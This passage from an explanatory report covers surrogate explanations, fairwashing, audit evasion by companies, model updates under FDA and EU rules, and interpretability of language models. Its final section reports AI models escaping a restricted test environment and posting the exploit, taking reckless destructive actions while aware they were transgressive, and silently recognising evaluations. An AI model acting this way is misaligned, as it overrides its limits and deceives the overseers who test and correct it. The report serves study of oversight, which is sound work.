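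An auditor may not catch such a surrogate by testing it on people the developer had not seen. Aïvodji and colleagues fitted each surrogate to one group, representing people who had demanded an explanation, and tested it on another. Fidelity and apparent fairness were about the same for both. Many of the surrogates, though not all, also worked for black boxes they had not been fitted to, so a developer could reuse a fairwashed surrogate for a different model. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of the census records agreed with three other types of model on 93% to 95%.

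Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk directly by finding the fairest and least fair surrogates at a given fidelity. If the range is wide, as it was for the census records, an approver learns little about the model's fairness from any one surrogate. If even the fairest surrogate is nearly as unfair as the model, there is little room for fairwashing. This check is useful, but whoever runs it needs the black box's own outputs.

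### Comparing fidelity between groups

The invented lender's honest and fairwashed surrogates distribute their errors differently between the groups. In each group, the honest one approves 95% of the applicants the model approves and 5% of those the model refuses. The fairwashed one approves 92% of the applicants the model approves in group A and 0% of those it refuses, while in group B the figures are 100% and 8%. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a detector that calculates these rates for each group, combines the differences between the groups into a single score, and reports fairwashing if the score exceeds a threshold.

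The threshold is necessary because honest surrogates also make a model look fairer. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate reproduces and F the share of its refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. If both rates are the same in each group, then:

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × model's gap

For the honest surrogate, T − F is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, so the 20-point gap appears as 18 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that some understatement is unavoidable whenever the model is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect. A developer accused of fairwashing can therefore blame a limited understatement on ordinary approximation error.

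A developer who knows about the detector can also fit a surrogate that stays just under the threshold. In one test on the COMPAS records, the black box had a gap of 21.4 percentage points, but a surrogate could show no gap and escape detection when the threshold was 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest gap the surrogate could show undetected to 10.7 points, which still let the developer hide half of the black box's gap.

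FRAUD-Detect works without access to the model, because the people who ask for the audit can supply their own data and the decisions they received. But an auditor who has those decisions, and knows which group each person belongs to, can calculate the model's gap without any surrogate. For the invented lender, the gap is 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points. The detector is useful for showing that a company's explanation was deceptive, which may matter in court. An approver who only wants to know how the model treats the two groups can ignore the explanation.

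### Fixing the procedure in advance

Another approach is to take away the developer's freedom to choose which explanation to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied counterfactual explanations. Several can be true of the same decision, so a company can pick among them. In their example, a lender tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. The lender had claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but it didn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man.

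This kind of selection is hard to detect even when the company shares its code. In one experiment, a company claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor checking ten explanations would have found nothing wrong, but among 100, eight broke the stated rule. Random variation in the software also affected the explanations about as much as the secret restriction did, and sometimes more. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

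The approver could specify a surrogate's extraction method, data and random settings before the developer sees any results, then rerun the extraction to confirm the tree. This would stop the pump's manufacturer from comparing two trees and submitting the safer-looking one, but not from adjusting the network until the specified procedure produced a reassuring tree. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduces an attack of this type, in which modified versions of a discriminatory model cause LIME and SHAP to present the discriminatory feature as unimportant. AXE, a measure of explanation quality, always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones, so auditors can detect at least this attack, though a different one might get past the measure.

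### Letting the regulator choose the explanation

A regulator can go further and decide what the explanation should describe. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats approval as a game between a regulator and a lender whose interests differ. The regulator can read only a simple summary of the lender's model, based on a few variables. It can either restrict the lender to models simple enough to read in full or allow complex models whose summaries meet its conditions. The lender then picks the permitted model that suits it best.

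The approach was tested on US credit records, with more than 500 features and over 200,000 borrowers in the training data. Without regulation, the lender's model would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced this gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. When the regulator set conditions on a summary of the model's average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the summary covered the variables most closely related to differences between the groups, the gap fell almost to zero and the predictions remained good.

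This is the best evidence that an explanation can work even when the developer's interests conflict with the approver's. It also shows why a general-purpose surrogate is a poor choice, since a surrogate fitted to the model's average behaviour may miss the behaviour that worries the regulator. Blattner and colleagues accept that full transparency is still best when the two sides' interests differ greatly, or when a simple model performs almost as well. Their method also assumes that the summary describes the model the lender uses. To ensure this, the regulator has to compute the summary from the deployed model's outputs, which requires access to that model.

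Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a smaller version of the same idea by letting the six remaining students ask for different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the share is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model itself and far from the 88% among those who saw the most misleading surrogate.

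### What an audit of the model can miss

An auditor who examines the deployed model directly still needs honest answers and a fair sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examines audits in which the company chooses the sample. It measures fairness as the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. Regulators often require at least 0.8. A supervisor with access to the full data ran seven statistical tests to check whether the sample was representative. The table lists the highest ratio that a manipulated sample reached while passing every test.

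| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A company could therefore reach the required 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, even with the larger sample. On the other four, the tests kept it well below 0.8. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to demand large samples, combine several tests and not let the company choose the cases. A supervisor who holds the full data can also calculate the true ratio without the company's sample.

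Even if the auditor chooses the cases, the company can give false answers. It might respond to the auditor with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers, much as Volkswagen built cars that reduced their emissions when they detected a test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) found that almost all the manipulation strategies it examined could hide a model's unfairness completely. It proposes that auditors include cases whose correct answers they already know, because changing answers to look fair tends to make more of them wrong. But models also make mistakes when nobody has manipulated their answers, so the auditor needs a good estimate of the real model's accuracy before treating extra errors as evidence of fraud.

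*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an audit in which the company cannot tell which of its answers count. To be likely to pass, the company must make its answers fair across the whole pool of possible cases, not just the sample. The auditor can add a few check items to the sample to get another chance of catching altered answers. Cheating is easier when one group is much smaller than the other, because the company has to change fewer answers.

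The timing of the sample matters too. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that learns which cases the auditor checked and then deploys a different model that gives the same answers on those cases. Let B be the number of cases checked, s the size of the larger group, and N the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. The company can then increase the gap by at least:

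(N − B) ÷ s

Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people and the audited model approves half of each. The company could approve the 500 it had refused in one group and refuse the 500 it had approved in the other, so N is 1,000. After an audit of 200 cases, it could still create a gap of 80 percentage points. This is a worst case because it assumes the model can give any answer to any person. The ordinary models in the paper's experiments could deviate less. The theorem does not apply if the company has to commit to a model before the auditor draws a random sample, because the audit's error is then limited to the usual sampling error.

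There are also limits to what an auditor can learn about a model's reasons by running it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons in the same way about every group, because this cannot be determined from observed data without assumptions about cause and effect. An auditor can find out whether a model uses race directly by changing the recorded race in an application and rerunning the model, but finding out whether it uses zip code as a stand-in for race requires further assumptions about how the two are related.

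### Penalties and a simpler demand

Penalties could give developers a reason to be honest, but the effect of a penalty depends on the chance of detection. If a company gains $1 million from a deceptive explanation and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make the deception unprofitable on average. Deception is also difficult to prove when an honest surrogate would have understated the problem too. Lafargue and colleagues assume a rule that doesn't require proof of intent. The company is liable if its model breaks the fairness standard or if its sample doesn't allow a proper evaluation.

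Making companies pay for the harm their models cause would address the conflict of responsibility that Rudin describes, and it would not involve the explanation. It works best when victims can recognise the harm. A patient who stops breathing after a dose from the pump has an obvious complaint, but someone refused a loan may never learn that the model treated other applicants better.

An approver who suspects that a surrogate makes the black box look better than it is can also ask the developer to use the surrogate instead. In the bail experiment, this would have reduced accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points and removed race and gender from the decision, although other features would still have carried differences between groups. If the invented lender made the switch, its approval gap would halve.

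## Changes to the model after approval

A hospital board that approves the infusion pump has evidence about one network, used on one kind of patient and described by one tree. Any of these can change while the pump is in service. The manufacturer may retrain or replace the network. Doctors may start prescribing other drugs, so the same network is used on a different kind of patient. The manufacturer may also correct the tree without changing the network.

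Update drift is the growing mismatch between an approved surrogate and a deployed model that has changed since approval. The board's evidence can also go out of date if the model stays the same but the environment or the surrogate changes.

### What each change undermines

| Evidence | The model changes | The environment changes | The surrogate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tests of the model | Repeat | Repeat if the mix of inputs differs | Still valid |
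| Fidelity | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again |
| Proved limit on the gap between the outputs | Valid only with an allowance for the update | Valid for inputs in the same region | Valid only with an allowance for the revision |
| Proof that the surrogate is safe despite small errors | Still valid | Prove again | Prove again |
| Shield's safety guarantee | Still valid | Prove again | Prove again if the shield uses the surrogate |

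Retraining the network does not affect a safety proof about the surrogate, because that proof concerns only the surrogate and the system it controls. But the surrogate can no longer be assumed to match the network. Revising the tree does not change how the pump treats patients, so direct tests of the network still count, but the board may have approved the network for reasons that the new tree does not support.

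A change in the environment is the easiest to miss, because neither model's files change. It can come from an update to another model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that links AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, using that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first vendor then recalibrates its model, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives risk scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, and it may perform worse although it hasn't changed.

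### Carrying a proved limit forward

A proof about the old network can cover a new one if the two are close enough. In the one-dimensional system, any network whose output stays within 0.5 of the surrogate's keeps the state between −1 and 1. With E for the surrogate, B for the approved network and B′ for the updated one, the following holds for every input x:

|E(x) − B′(x)| ≤ |E(x) − B(x)| + |B(x) − B′(x)|

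Suppose engineers proved that the approved network stays within 0.3 of the surrogate. If they can show that an update never changes the network's output by more than 0.2 for any state between −1 and 1, the updated network is within 0.5 of the surrogate and needs no new safety proof. An update that changed the output by 0.25 could push the state from 1 to 1.05, outside that range.

Small updates add up, so the reserve covers either one update of 0.2 or four of 0.05. After that, the engineers have to measure the gap between the surrogate and the newest network directly. They may find that some of the reserve is left, because later updates can reverse earlier ones or bring the network closer to the surrogate.

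The engineers must prove the size of the update for the whole interval, and this is easy if they have retrained only the last layer. Suppose that layer multiplies ten values, each between 0 and 1, by ten weights and adds a constant. If no weight has moved by more than 0.015 and the constant has moved by at most 0.05, the output has moved by at most:

10 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.2

Differential verification is an option for changes throughout the network. It suits a retrained network well because the layers are usually the same as before and the weights are similar. A replacement with a different structure would lose that advantage.

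### Why a fidelity score has no reserve

If the pump's manufacturer knows only that the tree agreed with the old network on 98% of requests, the tree's fidelity to a new network could be anything from 0% to 100%. To narrow this down, the manufacturer has to run both networks on the same requests and count the answers that changed:

new rate of disagreement ≤ old rate of disagreement + share of answers changed

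An update that changes 1% of answers leaves fidelity at 97% or more. But nobody has proved that 97% is safe. The board therefore has no equivalent of the 0.5 in the one-dimensional system and cannot tell how much change it can tolerate.

Fidelity can even rise when an update makes the network dangerous. Suppose the pump contains the safe network, which blocks all 100 hazardous requests in the log and disagrees with the tree on 200 harmless ones. After an update, the network agrees with the tree on those 200 but allows all 100 hazardous requests, so fidelity rises from 98% to 99%. Counting the changed answers, 300 in 10,000, would at least show that the network's behavior had changed, and rerunning it on the 100 hazardous requests would show that it now allows them.

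A surrogate that still fits after an update may be misleading. Aïvodji and colleagues found that many fairwashed surrogates, which make an unfair model look fair, also fit models they were not made for.

### Reusing an old proof

When an update is too large for the reserve, engineers can still reuse some of the work from the old proof. Verifiers often prove a property by splitting it into cases. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so a verifier can treat the neuron being off and the neuron being on as separate cases. It can then split each case again on another neuron until every case is easy to settle.

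Normally a verifier starts from a single case for each new network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that instead starts from the final set of cases in the old proof, after removing splits that helped little. It also favours the kinds of split that worked before. The verifier still checks every case on the new network, so the result is a proof about that network and doesn't rely on the old verdict. The old and new networks must have the same architecture.

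*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to prepare for updates. Engineers replace each weight with a range of values and compute the outputs that any network within those ranges could produce. If all of these outputs are acceptable, an updated network whose weights stay within the ranges needs no new analysis. Wider ranges allow larger updates but make the computed outputs less precise, and at some point the analysis can no longer prove that every output is acceptable.

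Suppose the network in the one-dimensional system computes u = wx, with a single weight w. The next state is then (1 + w)x, so the system stays between −1 and 1 for every w from −2 to 0. An engineer can prove this without a surrogate and then approve any retrained weight in that range. The proof covers even a change from −0.4 to −1.2, which would move the output at x = 1 by 0.8, four times the reserve in the argument based on the surrogate.

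Sometimes the requirement changes but the network stays the same. For example, a hospital may raise the breathing rate below which the pump must block a dose. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes that earlier work on reusing proofs mostly dealt with changes to the network. Its method records combinations of "on" and "off" neurons that the verifier has found impossible. A combination that is impossible throughout a region of inputs is also impossible in any smaller region inside it, so the verifier can skip that combination when checking a narrower question.

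### New shields for changed conditions

A shield's guarantee depends on the equations that describe the system, so engineers have to build a new shield when those equations change. To test how long this takes, Zhu and colleagues trained large networks, each of which took at least 1,500 seconds to train. They then changed the simulated environment and extracted a new program and invariant without retraining the network.

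| Change | Network's violations in 1,000 runs without shield | Time to build new shield | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole: pole 0.15 metres longer | 3 | 239 seconds | 0.008 |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kilograms heavier | 77 | 581 seconds | 8.7 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 metres longer | 76 | 483 seconds | 7.1 |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle to avoid | 203 | 392 seconds | 108 |

Building a shield was therefore about 2.5 to 6 times as fast as training such a network. The shield's overall advantage was slightly larger than this speedup, because a retrained network would still have lacked a safety proof.

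Keeping the old network avoided retraining, but the shield sometimes had to override it. With the longer pole, the shield overrode it 8 times in total across 1,000 runs. With the new obstacle, which had not been in its training, the shield overrode it about once every 46 decisions. Retraining may be worth the time in the second case, with the new shield keeping the car safe until the new network is ready.

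Zhu and colleagues also knew exactly what had changed and could write it into their equations. If a hospital doesn't notice that patients have started taking another sedative, nobody will build a new shield for the pump, and the old one will keep mispredicting the effect of each dose.

Replacing the network is less of a problem. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, but their shield checks each action against the invariant, whatever produced the action, so it would keep the system safe with a retrained network or an entirely different one. The shield might intervene more often, because the program imitates the old network and the new one may repeatedly propose actions that would take the system outside the invariant. The operator should therefore compare the intervention rate before and after the update.

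Alarms that depend on disagreement are less durable. Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds in their tool Aegis by simulating particular networks, so they would have to choose and test the thresholds again after an update.

### Change control plans in the United States

Most medical software has no shield, so regulators have to decide which updates need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer obtain approval for some updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. As the FDA explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

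- a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps this structure. A manufacturer that follows the plan can release each listed update without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An update that misses its pass mark is outside the plan and will probably need a new application.

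StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, summarises an FDA example in which software monitors intensive care patients' vital signs and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of real emergencies the model detects does not fall by more than a margin set in advance.

The tests in such a plan apply to the modified device itself. The FDA wants test data that the developers did not use in training, generally from different hospitals. If a retrained model missed its pass mark, a new decision tree with reassuring rules would not make up for the failure.

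The FDA is nevertheless agreeing to models that do not exist yet, so at the time of approval it relies on something other than the model that will run, as it would if it approved a surrogate. The difference is that the manufacturer has to test each new model before releasing it. But the manufacturer runs those tests itself, keeps the results in its own records, and has an interest in passing. The FDA can treat a departure from the plan as a violation of the law and seize the product, which gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful if it expects the FDA to find out.

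Repeated updates also make a fixed test weaker. Suppose the pump's plan requires each new network to block all of 100 freshly sampled hazardous requests. A network that wrongly allows 3% of such requests has about a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer submits 20 networks this bad over several years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Doubling the sample to 200 requests would reduce that chance to about 4%.

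The margin for lost performance can accumulate in the same way. If each version's detection rate for emergencies may be one percentage point lower than the previous version's, ten updates could lower the rate by ten points. If the manufacturer has to compare every version with the one the FDA originally authorised, the total loss cannot exceed one point. Under a similar FDA rule, a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the existing device as it was before any updates under that device's plan.

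The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself and for updates that differ between hospitals. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic changes. A surrogate extracted before the software ships would be of little use here, since each hospital could end up with a different model.

Some manufacturers do not control the model their product depends on. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Such devices can change when someone alters the underlying model, the prompts or the guardrails, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA has not yet set policy, but it is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. That monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's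 own, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act compares later changes with the first approved version. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness, documentation and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment. If another company or a hospital makes the change, it takes on the provider's duties.

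Systems that keep learning in use can avoid reassessment if the provider described the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them, because such changes do not count as substantial. This resembles an FDA change control plan. Schnurr points out that it gives providers a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment takes more work but leaves fewer updates to reassess.

Schnurr gives several examples in which the line is hard to draw, all involving software that ranks job applicants:

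- The employer retrains the model every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy for different demographic groups.
- The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides. The code and the training data stay the same.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

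In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. Schnurr wants them to exempt routine updates from a new assessment, because companies might otherwise delay improvements to avoid one. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lenient rules, are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series his paper belongs to. But he also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. This would deal with small changes that together use up the reserve in a proof.

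As in the United States, the assessment concerns the system that will run. Explanations fall under the requirements on transparency and documentation. If the pump's manufacturer had included the tree in its technical documentation, retraining the network could make that documentation wrong even if the new network was safer. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, the manufacturer would have to update the affected documents but would not have to repeat tests on unchanged aspects of the product.

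These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed them, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. A company with an old, flawed system could therefore avoid these duties by not improving it.

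### Fixed versions and delayed fixes

The simplest protection against update drift is to approve one exact version and forbid any other. The approver can record a cryptographic hash of the model's file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The pump can then check the code and run only a file that matches. The tests and proofs then apply to the model in use, and investigators know which version was running when something went wrong.

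A fixed version still needs review when its surroundings change. Véliz and colleagues' cancer program became unreliable because a factory closed, not because anyone updated it. An approver could therefore set several triggers for renewed approval:

- an update whose proved size exceeds the reserve left in the safety proof
- any hazardous test request that the old version blocked and the new one allows
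- a change in the settings, such as a cut-off, that the tests did not cover
- a marked change in the patients or in the shield's intervention rate
- a set date, in case a change has gone unnoticed

Renewed approval takes time, and a known fault stays in service until it is complete. Suppose the pumps in a group of hospitals receive 100 hazardous requests a day, and the network wrongly allows one of them. The manufacturer has a fix, but the review takes 90 days, during which patients receive 90 dangerous doses. Releasing the fix at once might do less harm even if it carries some risk. If there is a 5% chance that the new network allows ten hazardous requests a day, and the hospitals would need 30 days to notice and go back to the old one, the expected number of dangerous doses over the same 90 days is:

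0.05 × (30 × 10 + 60 × 1) = 18

On these figures, a rule that always made the manufacturer wait would cause five times as many dangerous doses as immediate release. But if the board has already approved the tree as a controller in its own right, the hospitals can switch off the network and use the tree alone during the board's 90-day review. If the tree blocks every hazardous request, nobody receives a dangerous dose in the meantime. A diagnostic model usually has no such fallback, so its approver has to choose between a known fault and a fix that nobody outside the company has checked.

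## Surrogate explanations of large language models

A hospital can use the pump's tree instead of its network because three readable rules can do the network's whole job. No readable tree can do the job of a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The person approving the model therefore can't read a surrogate of the whole model or ask the developer to run one instead.

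Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. They make surrogates of parts of the model by replacing some of its components with ones that people can interpret and leaving the rest unchanged. An approver can then learn something about the steps inside the model as well as its outputs. But this work requires the model's weights, which many developers do not release.

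### How researchers build a replacement model

Most language models are transformers. Each layer typically contains attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so people learn little by examining neurons one at a time.

At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of units called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". They built the replacement in three steps:

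1. Run the original model on text and record what enters and leaves each MLP.
2. Train the transcoder to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the MLPs' outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.
3. Put the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLPs' outputs, and keep the original attention.

The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. People can hope to read transcoders this large only because roughly a hundred features are active at each token.

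The replacement model built with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But a language model resembles a policy, since each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Even if two models had an independent 98% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they would write the same 100-token answer only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

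Errors also build up in the replacement, as they do in a copied policy, because the transcoder learned from the original model's internal values but now receives values changed by its own earlier errors.

### A perfect match on one prompt

To study a single prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back. If y is an MLP's output and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, the error is e = y − ŷ, and the local replacement model uses:

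ŷ + e = y

They also hold the attention patterns and a rescaling step called normalization at their values from the original model. The local replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

A transcoder that always output zero would also achieve this perfect fidelity, because e would then equal y, so the fidelity is not evidence of a good explanation. An approver needs to know how much of the answer comes from the features and how much from the errors.

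Ameisen and colleagues draw the computation as an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature, input token and error contributes to later features and to the answer. An error has no incoming arrows because nothing in the graph accounts for it. The errors' contribution to the answer varies by prompt. Leaving them out changed the most likely token on half of the test prompts, which gives a rough idea of how much they matter overall.

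People can't read a complete graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then sort the remaining nodes, often hundreds, into groups by hand.

Holding attention fixed also limits the graph, which shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In one test, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traced the three letters back to the right words, but "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" affects the output mainly by directing attention.

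### Testing an explanation on the original model

Two models can reach the same answer by different steps, so Ameisen and colleagues change features inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. The researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, multiplying their activity by −1, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The size estimate was preserved, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

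The effects generally matched the graphs across prompts, with some deviations. The researchers again kept attention fixed, so they did not test the part of the computation that the graphs leave out.

These experiments serve the same purpose for a language model as running the network on a suspicious request does for the pump, but each covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe how features interact across all prompts, and found that many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together and so have no effect. Correcting for this made more of the connections interpretable but introduced other distortions. The method therefore works best for local explanations, which can expose a fault more easily than rule one out.

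*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude Haiku in a variety of contexts. Anthropic later released software for tracing models whose weights are public. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), it described the graphs this software produces as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Outsiders can check explanations of those models themselves, but they depend on Anthropic for Claude, whose weights are not public.

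A newer method produces explanations in plain English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of language models. The first turns a set of Claude's internal values into a written description, and the second tries to recover the values from that description. Anthropic trains the pair so that the recovered values match the originals. A sentence can help the second model and still mislead a human reader, so accurate recovery does not prove the description true. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reports using independent methods to corroborate what the descriptions suggested.

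### Compact proofs

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps prove something about the original model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

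A computer can prove a transformer's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Every extra number in the sequence would multiply the work by more than 64. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the transformers do the task. Attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in its value, and the transformer copies the numbers it attends to into its output. The output is therefore usually the largest number, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

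With this explanation, the computer can set a lower limit on accuracy for all sequences by checking only those with at most three different numbers. The proof uses the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. Relying on more of the explanation shortens the proof further but weakens the limit.

| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
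| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third lowers it much more, although the transformers themselves are just as accurate. Their weights contain small irregularities that the explanation does not cover. If ten of these can each shift an output by up to 0.1, the shifts may largely cancel out, but a proof that can't show this has to allow for a total shift of 1. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of worst cases a key obstacle to using the method. They also found some evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter limits for a proof of a given length.

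*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. If the program is sound, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee or lengthen the proof, but it can't make the guarantee false. An approver with the weights would not have to trust the developer who wrote the explanation. An approver who reads a fairwashed surrogate and a fidelity score has no such protection.

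Like fidelity, the guaranteed accuracy is an average, so a model could meet the guarantee and still err on every dangerous input. Gross and colleagues' framework accepts any formally defined measure of performance, so an approver could ask for a proof about dangerous inputs alone. But it is difficult to define "dangerous" precisely enough for a proof.

The other limitation is the size of the models the method can handle. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), that use compact proofs. Wu and colleagues also worked with small networks trained on a mathematical task, and the method still seems far from covering a commercial language model. Even for a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a proof of the second type would involve up to 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens.

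### Interpretability in release decisions

Without such proofs, developers rely mainly on tests to decide whether to release language models. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and faults, and sometimes in risk reports, where they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic has included interpretability evidence in both, and much of that evidence counted against its models.

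In 2026, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took unauthorised actions in tests. One escaped from a restricted environment and posted about the exploit on public websites. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. A model's stated reasons can miss such features. These signs appeared even when the model's written reasoning gave no hint of them, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card in *Section 4a*. The summary also describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing, by a team that included interpretability specialists, before Anthropic's staff could use the model in agentic tools.

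Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview, but for a different reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held back general release of models in this class until June because it first wanted stronger safeguards against hacking. The blogger thezvi reprints his statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic nevertheless released Fable 5, a version with additional safeguards, for general use. Testers had already seen the behaviour, so the analyses mainly ruled out an innocent mistake as the explanation.

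Interpretability can also show that a test is less informative than it looks. Noqta (2026) reported that before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders flagged cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to situations the model does not believe are tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

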